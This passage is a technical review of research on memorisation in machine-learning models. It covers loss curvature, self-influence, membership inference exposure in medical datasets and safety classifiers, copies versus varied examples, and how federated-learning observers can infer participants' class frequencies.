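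Torkamani and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither retraining nor a record of training. For each example, it compares how well the other examples of its class cover its output scores with how well the whole dataset covers them. An example that its own class covers poorly is likely to be memorised. At the best of five settings, the correlation was −0.76 and the measure found only 88 of the 500 most memorised images, which is still clearly better than the loss.

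### Curvature of the loss

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) measured how sharply the loss curves around an image. They nudged the pixels in random directions, recorded how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changed, and averaged the squared change over all epochs. If a network has fitted an isolated image by drawing a tight boundary around it, a small nudge should change the gradient a lot.

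They report a cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Zhao and Triantafillou found Spearman correlations of about 0.7, which are better evidence. They also found that calculating the curvature took about twice as long as training the model on CIFAR-10, and about 2.4 times as long on CIFAR-100.

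Curvature and memorisation scores rank duplicates with conflicting labels differently, such as one photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, such pairs made up 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, but they didn't stand out in the memorisation scores. Garg and colleagues suggest that the models behind the scores hadn't trained long enough, and that leaving out random parts of the data makes scores for duplicates unreliable. The definition of memorisation also contributes, because a model gives two identical images the same label, so their scores can't add up to more than one and at most one of them can rank near the top.

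*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) derives a theoretical upper limit on an example's memorisation score, which rises with the example's curvature. Low curvature therefore implies low memorisation under the theorem's assumptions, but an example with high curvature may still have a low memorisation score.

A measure that tracks memorisation across a whole model can still fail for individual examples. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on small sets of faces and photographs. Average loss curvature on training images rose as the generators began to reproduce those images, and it diverged from the average on held-out images around when copying accelerated. But the curvature of an individual image didn't predict how often the generator copied it.

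### Self-influence

The gradient's size also leaves out how many other examples push the weights the same way. Self-influence, an estimate of how much an example's own loss would rise if it were removed from the training set, takes this into account:

self-influence ≈ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the example's gradient and *H* contains the second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the weights. Multiplying *g* by the inverse of *H* shrinks it in directions where other examples already constrain the weights, which is the dilution account expressed in terms of gradients. Two examples might both have gradients of length 1. If the total loss has a curvature of 100 along the first gradient, because many examples of the same class depend on the same weights, and a curvature of 1 along the second, the self-influences are 0.01 and 1. The second example affects its own prediction a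 hundred times as much as the first, although their gradients are equally large.

Zheng and Jiang used a version of this formula to rank sentences by memorisation. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of deep networks. Usynin and colleagues cite several studies in which such estimates correlated poorly with the true effect of removing an example, especially in large and deep networks. They recommend retraining where feasible.

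Dorseuil and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying the formula only to the last layer. With two classes it reduces to

self-influence = residual error ÷ (1 − residual error) × leverage

where a weighted form of leverage measures how unusual the example's features are. To test it, they ran LiRA with 200 comparison models and identified the 1% of examples that it detected most reliably. They then checked how many of these were among the top 5% according to each cheap measure, where a random ranking would find 5%. The self-influence rows use a slightly corrected form of the formula.

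| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Blood cell images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, on examples the model trained on | 53.7% | 23.5% | 74.3% |
| Loss, on examples it did not train on | 74.6% | 43.2% | 85.7% |
| Gradient norm, trained on | 36.8% | 12.3% | 82.3% |
| Gradient norm, not trained on | 30.8% | 10.1% | 88.1% |
| Self-influence, trained on | 62.8% | 36.8% | 90.4% |
| Self-influence, not trained on | 78.8% | 47.8% | 95.9% |

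The loss identifies vulnerable examples much better if the model hasn't trained on them. We would expect this from the identity, because once a model fits all its training examples, they differ almost entirely in how badly it does on each one when that example is left out of training. The result also supports using new examples to measure class sensitivity. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient norm does worse than the loss whether or not the model has trained on the examples. For a language model fine-tuned on film reviews, it found 5.3% of the vulnerable examples, hardly better than chance. One possible reason is that a gradient's length also depends on how strongly an input activates the network, which needn't be related to how unusual the input is.

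Self-influence did better than the loss in seven of the eight main tests, although the difference was negligible in the film-review test. On a 100-class version of ImageNet it did worse, with 18.3% against 22.1%. Some of those networks had fitted up to 99% of their training data, and Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss is then a poor measure of how hard an example was to learn.

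A last-layer formula can work even though Feldman and Zhang found little memorisation in the last layer. It uses the features and errors that the whole network produces, which can show that an example is unusual even if the last layer stores nothing about it. Extending the calculation to all layers of a small CIFAR-10 network took over two hours per model instead of 30 seconds and found fewer of the vulnerable examples. But the extension worked only with a large numerical correction that distorts its estimates, so the comparison is weak evidence about where in the network memorisation happens.

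### From class sensitivity to memorisation

Residual errors can't be negative, so the identity implies a limit:

mean memorisation in probability ≤ mean residual error on new examples

If a class has a residual error of 0.05 on new pictures, its mean memorisation can't be above 0.05, but with a residual error of 0.60 it could be anything up to 0.60, including zero. To the extent that class sensitivity tracks residual error, low sensitivity is evidence against widespread memorisation in a class, while high sensitivity mainly indicates that the model does badly on new examples from that class.

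High sensitivity is evidence of memorisation once we know that the model has also fitted the class's training examples. Anyone with the data can check this in seconds by computing the training accuracy for each class, but a server in federated learning generally can't. High overall training accuracy isn't enough, because a model can achieve it without fitting a minority class.

A class average also doesn't show how many examples a model has memorised. If the common class in the illustration has 5,000 examples and the fitted rare class has 50, a mean of 0.03 in the common class could come from 150 fully memorised examples, and a mean of 0.58 in the rare class could come from 29. A randomly chosen member of the rare class would be far more likely to be memorised, but most of the memorised examples would belong to the common class, despite its low sensitivity.

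## Whether the number of examples or their distinctiveness decides

A model may be far more likely to memorise a member of a rare class than a member of a common one. The cause could be the low class count, or rare classes could contain more examples that resemble nothing else in the data. These causes are hard to separate because cutting a class from 5,000 pictures to 50 also removes most of the pictures that resembled the remaining ones. The power law for membership inference doesn't show which is responsible, since it includes both the class count and an example's distance from its class mean.

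### Exposure of individual patients

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured membership inference patient by patient in seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays, and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on each record and about 100 had not.

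Their measure of a record's exposure is the area under the curve (AUC). Here it is the probability that a model trained on the record gives the correct label more confidence than a model trained without it. An AUC of 0.5 means that the record leaves no detectable trace, and an AUC of 1 means that the test always succeeds. If the confidences follow bell curves,

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, on a log-odds scale, among models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for the other models. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If training on a record raises the confidence by one standard deviation, the AUC is 0.76. An AUC of 0.95 takes a rise of about 2.3 standard deviations.

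A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient. Every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients, and the test identified some patients almost perfectly. The test did little better than guessing across all records together, because a few exposed patients hardly change an average. Reporting the overall success at a very low false positive rate, now standard practice, didn't reveal their exposure either.

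Chance can't explain the near-perfect scores. With 100 models in each group, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.04 near 0.5 and less than 0.02 near 0.95. But taking the highest score among a patient's images inflates modest scores. The mammography patients contributed about 19 images each, and the highest of 19 independent scores would average about 0.57 even if no image had a detectable effect on the models.

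### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared each group's share of the 1% of records with the highest AUC with its share of the whole dataset. In the table, +100% would mean that a group has twice as many of these most exposed records as expected from its size. Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes.

| Dataset | Group | Change in share among the most exposed 1% |
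|---|---|---|
| Emergency records (MIMIC-IV-ED) | Black patients | +31% |
| | Patients with Medicaid | +126% |
| | Patients with cancer | +18% |
| Mammograms (EMBED) | Benign tumour finding | +60% |
| | Finding suspicious of malignancy | +1,179% |
| | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |

The researchers attribute these differences at least partly to group size. Most groups with large excesses made up less than 20% of their dataset, and across all the comparisons, smaller groups tended to have larger excesses.

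Class size can't fully explain the mammogram results. The models learned to predict only breast density, so images with suspicious findings don't form a class of their own, and a low class count can't directly explain why they supply nearly 13 times their expected share. These images may look unusual within their density class, or they may be concentrated in a rare one. Fatty and extremely dense breasts are label classes, and both are uncommon, yet one is far more over-represented than the other.

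The correlation with group size is also only weak to moderate, so size leaves most of the variation unexplained. In four of the largest datasets, Knolle and colleagues divided the patients in 17 ways, such as by race, sex or insurance, and four of these divisions showed no significant difference in exposure. They also warn that differences in breast density probably confound the racial comparison in the mammography data.

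Even the weak correlation may partly be an artefact of the measure used for a group's excess, the Pearson residual. This is (*O* − *E*) ÷ √*E*, where *O* is the number of the group's records among the most exposed and *E* is the number its size predicts. Suppose the most exposed 1% is 1,000 records, and one group has 2% of the patients and another has 98%. If members of the small group are five times as likely to be highly exposed, the small group's residual is about +16 and the large group's is about −2. If members of the large group are five times as likely instead, the small group's residual is about −4 and the large group's is about +0.5. Only a small group can have a large positive residual, so the measure would be biased towards small groups even if size had no effect on exposure.

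### Why a small group also has to be different

A derivation in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* shows how count and distinctiveness depend on each other. It starts from the influence formula, by which including an example changes the model's score for that example by approximately

(1 ÷ *n*) × *s*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

Here *n* is the size of the dataset, *g* is the example's gradient, *s* describes how its score changes with the weights, and *H* is the average curvature of the loss over all examples. If the model treats a group of *n₁* members separately, only its members contribute curvature in the directions that affect them, and that curvature has weight *n₁*/*n* in the average. Inverting *H* therefore multiplies the influence by *n*/*n₁*, which changes the factor in front from 1/*n* to 1/*n₁*.

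Any one of three conditions is enough for this result: the group has different features, it has separate weights, or its own members determine the nearby decision boundary. If none of these holds because the two groups are statistically identical, the curvature is the same in both and the factor stays at 1/*n*, however small the group is. In a dataset of 10,000, each member of a group of 100 could therefore have 100 times as much influence if the group is different from the rest as it would if the group were not.

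The paper's synthetic data can't separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of its distinctiveness, because the two vary together. Of 2,500 points, 20% belong to the minority group, which also has different features and a different mix of labels. The smallest combination of group and label has about 50 points, and its distribution also differs from the others. *Why Train More?* (2023) has the same limitation. It found that attacks always did better on an under-represented group than on randomly chosen examples, but the groups it added to the training data were outliers or came from different distributions.

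### Larger models and sharper images

Exposure can also rise while class counts stay the same. Knolle and colleagues trained increasingly large networks on the skin photographs. The share of images with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, 1 in 10,000 for a larger one of the same type, 1 in 1,000 for a Vision Transformer and 1 in 10 for a Vision Transformer trained on sharper images. This dataset doesn't identify patients, so each image counts as one patient.

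They attribute the increase to model capacity and see it as support for Feldman's theory that accurate models must fit atypical records. But the last and largest increase came from raising the resolution from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 pixels with nearly the same network. Sharper images contain more detail that can distinguish one picture from another, so this step may be better evidence for distinctiveness than for capacity. The transformers, unlike the smaller networks, had also been pretrained on millions of ordinary photographs.

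The number of highly exposed patients also rose with model size on one of the chest X-ray datasets, though exposure was generally lower. The transformers were less accurate at diagnosis than the smaller networks on that dataset, so greater exposure doesn't always come with better performance.

### Exposure in classes of equal size

If the number of examples per class alone determined exposure, all examples in a dataset with equal-sized classes should be about equally exposed. Khalil and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network that generalised well, with 91.8% accuracy on new images. They selected the training images that a loss-based test flagged at a 1% false positive rate and plotted the network's internal representations of them. Most lay at the borders of their class clusters, including a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large blue sky and a horse with a rider. A method that highlights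 the pixels behind a decision often picked out incidental details, such as the net, rather than the animal.

Since every CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, class size can't explain which images were exposed. But the selection was crude, because a simple loss test also flags images that are merely easy to classify. The plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, which can distort distances.

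*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence. Safety classifiers are models that flag harmful messages or users in distress, and their training data can include very private conversations. The researchers fine-tuned four language models as safety classifiers on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. For some they updated all the weights, and for others they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

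Under LoRA, the unsafe class seemed to resist membership inference almost entirely. The researchers then used a separate classifier, trained on other data, to select the examples in each class whose correct label it considered least likely. Membership inference worked better on these examples:

| Class | Rise in AUC under LoRA | Rise in AUC with all weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
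| Unsafe | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The unsafe class as a whole was fairly well protected under LoRA, but its hardest examples were less so. Both classes had the same number of examples, so class count can't explain the difference between them. In one classifier for detecting distress, the method identified 19% of the conversations flagged as distressed at a false positive rate of 5%, about 3.5 times as many as the standard test. Exposure also varied by subject, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.73 for controversial topics, where people often disagree about what is harmful, and a lower AUC for clearer categories such as financial crime.

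Hughes and colleagues call the selected examples "boundary" examples, but an example isn't necessarily near the decision boundary just because the separate classifier considers its given label very unlikely. The classifier may have been confidently wrong, possibly because the example was mislabelled. The selected examples are those with the highest residual error when a model hasn't trained on them, so memorising them can reduce error the most.

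They also tested whether the selected examples were outliers by measuring their distance from their nearest neighbours in three kinds of internal representation, and found no significant difference from other examples. This seems to contradict Khalil and colleagues, but distance from neighbours ignores labels. A message can have many close neighbours and still be hard to classify if most of them carry the other label. An example is apparently exposed because few similar examples share its label, rather than because it is isolated as such.

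A comparison of two small groups also suggests that distinctiveness matters, not just the number of examples. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) examined systems that explain a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most. Birds and clownfish were both minorities in a set of animal photographs. Pictures of birds, which were very different from the other pictures, were more than three times as likely to appear in these explanations. Clownfish, which look like ordinary fish apart from their colouring, differed only slightly from the rest of the data.

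### Changing only the class count

Distinctiveness can thus produce exposure even when classes are the same size. Researchers have tested whether count also matters by removing examples at random, which leaves the kinds of pictures in a class unchanged. When Kozal and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 to a tenth of its size, the most common memorisation score rose from about zero to about 0.1. The whole distribution of scores shifted, so the model's predictions on ordinary images must also have come to depend more on whether those images were in the training data.

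Zhou, Ma and Ge varied the number of examples of each digit within one dataset, giving the most common digit 100 times as many as the rarest. The rare examples had high estimated memorisation scores. But the counts fell in order from 0 to 9, so the rarest digit was always 9, which is easy to confuse with 4.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* used a version of ImageNet with many images removed from certain classes. A network trained with a penalty that suppressed memorisation failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on the larger classes sometimes improved. The paper concludes that memorisation helps when a class has too few examples, although such a strong penalty may also have hindered the rare classes in other ways.

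Relabelling the same kind of records also changes class counts. Truex and colleagues divided shopping histories into 10, 20 or 50 types of customer and trained a logistic regression model on each version. Membership inference was right 67%, 81% and 89% of the time, respectively. The finer division leaves fewer records in each class without making any shopping history more unusual. But it also makes the classes harder to tell apart, so more records lie near a border between classes.

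These experiments are good evidence that reducing the number of examples in a class increases memorisation. They don't establish whether the number matters in itself or because each remaining example has fewer others like it in the class.

### Copies of one example and examples of one kind

Research on language models seems to contradict all of this, because models reproduce frequently repeated text more often than rare text. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in research on memorisation in these models. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, reports two findings from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages from the training data reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

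The contradiction disappears once we distinguish copies of one example from different examples of one kind. Each copy of a paragraph produces the same gradient, so adding copies reinforces every detail, including those peculiar to that paragraph. Fifty different pictures of aeroplanes produce gradients that reinforce shared features such as wings and sky, while the effects of their individual details largely cancel. Adding varied examples therefore strengthens what they have in common and makes each one less necessary.

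Memorisation scores and duplication studies also measure the effects of removing different numbers of copies. Suppose that a model reproduces a paragraph in 90% of training runs with 16 copies in the data, 89% with 15 copies and 0% with none. Removing one copy lowers the rate by one percentage point, so that copy's memorisation score is close to zero. Duplication studies measure the effect of removing all 16, which lowers the rate by 90 points.

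Medical records have the same problem. Knolle and colleagues first split the data by record instead of by patient. They therefore underestimated the exposure of patients with several similar records, because a model that had not trained on one X-ray might still have trained on another of the same chest.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on how repeating a text affects its memorisation. They trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Into this text they inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, choosing at random how often each appeared, from 0 to 256 times. Together, the insertions made up less than 0.1% of the data.

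Memorisation rose with the number of copies and was stronger in the larger models. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, someone who knew most of its contents could get the larger model trained on the smaller dataset to supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. For some test questions, a single copy raised the model's score.

Models trained on the larger dataset memorised less when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's relative frequency as well as its number of copies. Part of this effect may come from forgetting, since copies are further apart in a longer training run. When the researchers inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them.

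They also expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily than passages from obscure ones, because the web contains more discussion of popular books. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones memorised passages from popular books only slightly more easily. More *related* text therefore mattered much less than more copies, although download counts, the measure of popularity, are only a rough guide to how much people write about a book.

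*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) comes close to separating the effects of count and distinctiveness in text. It compares sequences with the same number of copies but different structural complexity. With a moderate number of copies, sufficiently large models were less likely to memorise the more complex sequences. The relation was reversed in small models.

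The result for large models is the opposite of what findings from image classifiers suggest, but reproducing a text is a different task from remembering a label. A model can complete a predictable text after learning only a little about it, whereas a complex text contains more to store. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise found that many of the passages its language model could complete word for word were software licences and other boilerplate.

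To compare copies with varied examples in the same classifiers, Hughes and colleagues increased the training data to two or four times its original size, either by duplicating documents or by having another language model paraphrase them. The table gives the average change in AUC for the hard-to-classify examples.

| Training data | Exact copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the original amount | +0.11 | −0.08 |
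| Four times the original amount | +0.14 | −0.10 |

With exact copies, the AUC reached 0.955 in the worst case. The number of documents per class rose equally in both conditions, but exposure moved in opposite directions. This is the clearest evidence that adding examples to a class protects its members only if the new examples differ from the existing ones.

The fall in AUC doesn't mean the model had forgotten the content. Wei and colleagues trained language models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the personal details remained recoverable. At high repetition, the larger model was even more likely to supply them to someone who knew only the person's name. Paraphrasing may therefore hide which wording a model trained on while helping it learn the facts.

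There is also no sharp line between a copy and a new example. According to Merlin's summary, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. A minority class padded with cropped or slightly altered versions of the same few pictures may therefore behave more like a class of duplicates than like a larger class.

### An experiment that would separate them

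A decisive experiment would vary the class count and the number of similar examples independently, then measure the exposure of the same examples in every version. CIFAR-100 would suit this because its 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones. For example, oaks, maples, palms, pines and willows all belong to "trees", with 500 training images each. Researchers could train a network on the 20 broad labels, changing only the tree images in the training set.

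| Images in the "trees" class | Class count | Oaks |
|---|---|---|
| Oaks only | 500 | 500 |
| Five species equally | 500 | 100 |
| Oaks only | 100 | 100 |
| Five species equally | 100 | 20 |

The two middle rows matter most. If the number of examples in the class determines exposure, then by the square-root law an oak should be about 2.2 times as exposed in the class of 100 as in the mixed class of 500. If only the number of similar examples matters, it should be equally exposed in both. A fifth version, with 20 oaks repeated five times each, would show whether adding copies reduces exposure. Every version would have to include the same 20 oaks, and the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other species and broad classes so that no result depended on one kind of picture.

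None of the studies described here has separated the effects of class size and distinctiveness in a classifier. The nearest equivalent, *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, concerns diffusion models. Its theory represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, and sets the cloud's width and the class's share of the data separately. Width is the main influence on the order in which the model learns the classes and the order in which it later memorises their training examples. More varied classes come first, unless class frequency reverses the order. Image generators trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, behaved in broadly the same way.

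This suggests that variety matters more than the number of examples, but the study measures when memorisation begins, not how exposed each example ends up. A wide cloud also makes all the members of a class less alike, whereas the results on medical records and safety classifiers suggest that much of the exposure falls on a few unusual members of otherwise ordinary classes.

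## What an observer of model updates can infer about class frequencies

The effects of a class's size and variety are hard to separate in a finished model. Early updates are easier to interpret, because a network that hasn't learned anything yet gives every example nearly the same prediction. In federated learning, the server can use these updates to estimate how many examples of each class a participant has. These counts may reveal a shop's best-selling products or how many of a hospital's patients have a particular disease.

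An observer can infer class frequencies even if the model hasn't memorised individual examples. For instance, if a model predicted only the class frequencies, anyone could read them from its output, though it would have memorised no examples.

Class frequency has two opposing effects on updates. A common class has a larger class share of an update because the gradients of its examples add up. But once the participant has trained on those examples, the model has a lower class sensitivity for that class, so new examples of it change the weights less.

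### The class share of a first update

The class share is easiest to calculate for the output biases, where an example's gradient for class *c* is the probability that the model gives to *c*, minus 1 if the example belongs to *c*. Suppose that a participant has *n* examples, *n_c* of them in class *c*, and that the untrained model gives each of the *C* classes a probability of 1/*C*. Over all the examples, the probabilities add up to *n*/*C* and the subtractions to *n_c*. The summed gradient is therefore

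*n*/*C* − *n_c*

With 100 examples, ten classes and 30 examples of class *c*, the gradient for the bias of class *c* is 10 − 30 = −20. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the bias rises by 20 times the learning rate.

| Examples of the class | Summed bias gradient | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −20 | Rises |
| 10 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 2 | 8 | Falls |
| 0 | 10 | Falls |

When the total number of examples is fixed, each additional example of a class lowers that class's bias gradient by exactly one. Anyone who knows the total can therefore work out every class count from the bias gradients. The difficulty and variety of the class make no difference, and forty copies of one picture count as forty examples.

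Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning*, proved a version of this for any network with a softmax output and cross-entropy loss:

class frequencies = change in the biases ÷ learning rate + initial predicted probabilities

Here the participant averages the gradients over its examples instead of summing them. The result is exact if the output weights start at zero and the participant takes a single step on all its data. In simulations that met these conditions, the squared error was less than one billionth.

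Later in training, the model no longer gives every class the same probability, and the general relation is

class frequency = average probability of the class on the participant's data − average bias gradient

The server can calculate the gradient from a single-step update, but the average probability depends on private examples. Most methods therefore estimate how the model behaves on those examples by using auxiliary data, which are labelled examples of the same classes from another source. The gradient also shrinks as the shared model improves. If the model classifies all of a participant's data correctly and confidently, the average probability of each class equals its frequency and the gradient is zero, however uneven the data are.

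### Several steps of local training

Participants usually take many training steps before they send anything back, and the server sees only the total change. The server knows the model's predictions only at the first step, because every later step starts from a model that has already adjusted to the participant's data.

Suppose a classifier has only biases and is trained with a learning rate of 1 on data in which one class makes up 30%, another is absent and the other eight are equally common. The first step raises the bias of the common class by 0.20. Later steps raise it by less as the model's predictions approach the true frequencies, so after ten steps it has risen by about 1.09 instead of 2.0. Someone who assumed that all ten steps were as large as the first would estimate the common class at 21% instead of 30%, and the absent class at 3% instead of zero. In a real network, the features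 and the mix of examples in each batch also change at each step.

Class sensitivity differs because the server measures it on the model that the participant sends back. In the bias-only classifier, the first step lowers the residual error on new examples of the common class from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises it to 0.91 for the absent class. Further steps widen this difference. Very long training could eventually weaken this signal too, because a model that classifies new examples of every class well reacts weakly to all of them. When participants trained for 20 local epochs instead of one, the accuracy of the inference by Zhou and colleagues barely fell, from 88% to 87%, although they tested only four participants.

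### The sign of an absent class

Falling biases alone don't show whether a class is absent or just rare, as the table above shows for classes with zero and two examples. The output weights provide a better test. Their gradients also depend on the features they multiply, which in many networks are never negative because the layer below replaces negative values with zero.

If a participant has no examples of a class, all its examples push that class's score down, so with non-negative features none of the class's output weights can rise. Even a few examples of the class push its weights up, most strongly for features that are prominent in those examples and weak in others, so some weights usually rise even when the bias falls.

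*Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) proved that an absent class can't have a rising output weight under these conditions. The sign of the change, unlike its size, stays the same over many local steps, because each step pushes the weights in the same direction. The proof doesn't show that a class with no rising weights must be absent, because the other examples could outweigh those of a very rare class for every feature. In the experiments, though, the test identified every absent class for participants in five datasets, and it didn't mistake a class that made up only 1% of one participant's data for an absent one. The test is less reliable if the features can be negative, or if training includes weight decay, which pushes negative weights up towards zero.

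### Identifying the most common class

Zhou and colleagues used class sensitivity to identify the most common class in a participant's data. They trained models on data of known composition, then trained a separate classifier to predict the most common class from each model's pattern of sensitivity. The table gives their main results.

| Data | Most common class identified |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 89% |
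| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | 97% |
| Products-10K (simulated shops) | 78% |
| RAF-DB (facial expressions) | 88% |

The server in this study strengthened the signal by interfering with how it combined models, so a passive observer would probably do less well. A simpler version of the method, which used the sensitivity of one model without comparing successive rounds, was right 43% of the time on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% and 82% for the full method.

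The two realistic cases were also fairly easy, because one class was far ahead of the others. In the shops, the top category made up 35% of the records and the next 2.5%. In the facial expression data, the top class made up 67.5% and the next about 5%. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy is low when the two largest classes are almost equal, because the model is then similarly sensitive to both. It is unclear how large a lead the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results require, because the paper gives the top class a 40% share and a lead of 50 percentage points over the next, and a class's lead cannot exceed its share.

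### Estimating all the frequencies

Decaf estimates the whole class distribution by removing the absent classes and then looking for the mixture of single-class updates that best reproduces the participant's update. Dai and colleagues report that the largest error for any class is consistently below five percentage points when no class is absent, but their detailed results include larger errors. For participants with very uneven data but no absent class, the largest errors were 6 to 8 points on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. With VGG16, a larger network, Decaf estimated that one class made up 22% of a participant's facial expression data, when the true share was 5.8%.

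The estimates tend to err towards equal shares. One CIFAR-10 participant had only three classes, with shares of 40%, 10% and 50%, and the estimates were 37%, 25% and 38%. Another participant's two largest classes made up 24% and 20% of its data, but Decaf estimated them at 15.7% and 16.5%, reversing their order. These errors matter most for a minority class, where a few percentage points can double or triple the estimated share.

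Ramakrishna and Dán tested four estimators in a more realistic setting than their theorem assumes, with five local epochs and small batches. On CIFAR-10, the lowest typical error among the four was about 11 percentage points per class in the first round and about 4 points by the twentieth. Decaf's estimates, by contrast, were most accurate around the third round and then got worse.

The difference may come from what each method depends on. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to local gradients shrinking as the shared model learns everyone's data. Ramakrishna and Dán's estimators rely on approximations that are more accurate when the participant's model stays close to the shared one, which tends to happen later in training. But on MNIST, their best estimator's typical error rose from about 7 points to 12. So no single stage of training is safe for participants or best for every method.

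### Simulated participants and linked records

A server can also learn from simulations how class frequency affects a model. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, trained models for 900 simulated participants with known class frequencies. They recorded each model's accuracy on new examples of every class in each round, then trained another network to predict the frequencies from these records. The method uses models' tendency to generalise poorly to classes they have rarely seen. Because the simulations include the same classes as the real task, the predictions can also account for classes that are difficult at any frequency.

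The simulation method's advantage over Decaf depended on the data. When classes were nearly equal in size, Decaf was slightly more accurate on MNIST and on news articles, and the two were equally accurate on clothing images. When class sizes were uneven, the simulation method had an average error of about 1.4 percentage points per class on facial expression data, compared with 5.9 for Decaf, and 0.8 on MNIST, compared with 0.9.

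Results from images don't always hold for other kinds of data. *Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by the items it is linked to, such as a scientific paper by the papers it cites. An example's gradient therefore depends on its neighbours as well as its own label. The method also learns from simulated participants, but it uses the changes in the last layer.

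The error was summed over all classes and could be at most 2. When each participant had a random mixture of classes, the sum was between 0.09 and 0.23 on four datasets, compared with 0.34 to 1.05 for random guesses. When participants had only one class or one dominant class, it was between 0.78 and 1.68, which was worse than random guessing in three of the eight cases. Extreme imbalance therefore doesn't always make class frequencies easy to infer. Decaf also had large errors on these participants, although it had recovered single-class image datasets perfectly.

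### Shared predictions instead of weights

Some federated systems also keep the weights private. In federated distillation, participants run their models on a shared public dataset and send only the predictions, which the server combines into new training targets. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) found that these predictions still reveal class frequencies.

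A model trained on data with many cats and trucks gave pictures of horses an average probability of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". Its mistakes therefore favoured the most common classes in its training data. If a public dataset has equal numbers of each class, the model's average prediction over that dataset is an estimate of the class frequencies in its training data.

On CIFAR-10 data with strongly uneven classes, the largest error for any class averaged between 14 and 18 percentage points across three distillation systems, compared with 57 points for random guesses. The average error per class was 3 to 4 points. The method worked about as well when the private pictures came from CIFAR-10 and the public ones from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

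More local training increased the leak. Shi and colleagues compared the estimated and true class distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ. The divergence fell from 0.15 after two local epochs to 0.09 after six. This is consistent with the bias-only example, in which further steps bring the model's predictions closer to the class frequencies but make the total weight change harder to interpret.

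### What the observer needs to have

Most of these results assume that the server sees each participant's model separately and has some examples of every class. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) drops the first assumption, since its observer is an ordinary participant who sees only the combined model.

| Study | What the observer sees | Labelled data the observer has | Other assumptions |
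|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The combined model after each round | About as many examples per class as a typical participant | Roughly how many participants take part and how many classes each has |
| Zhou and colleagues | Each participant's model | 20 to 150 examples per class in most tests | The server can influence how models are combined |
| Ramakrishna and Dán | Each participant's model | None for one estimator, examples of every class for three | The learning rate, number of local epochs and size of the dataset |
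| Dai and colleagues | Each participant's model | As few as 2 examples per class | The learning rate |
| Ma and colleagues | Each participant's model over many rounds | Enough to simulate hundreds of participants | The task and its classes |
| Nakarmi and colleagues | Changes in each participant's last layer over 50 rounds | A fifth of the original dataset | The task and its classes |
| Shi and colleagues | Each participant's predictions | A public dataset with a balanced mix of classes | The server chooses the public examples |

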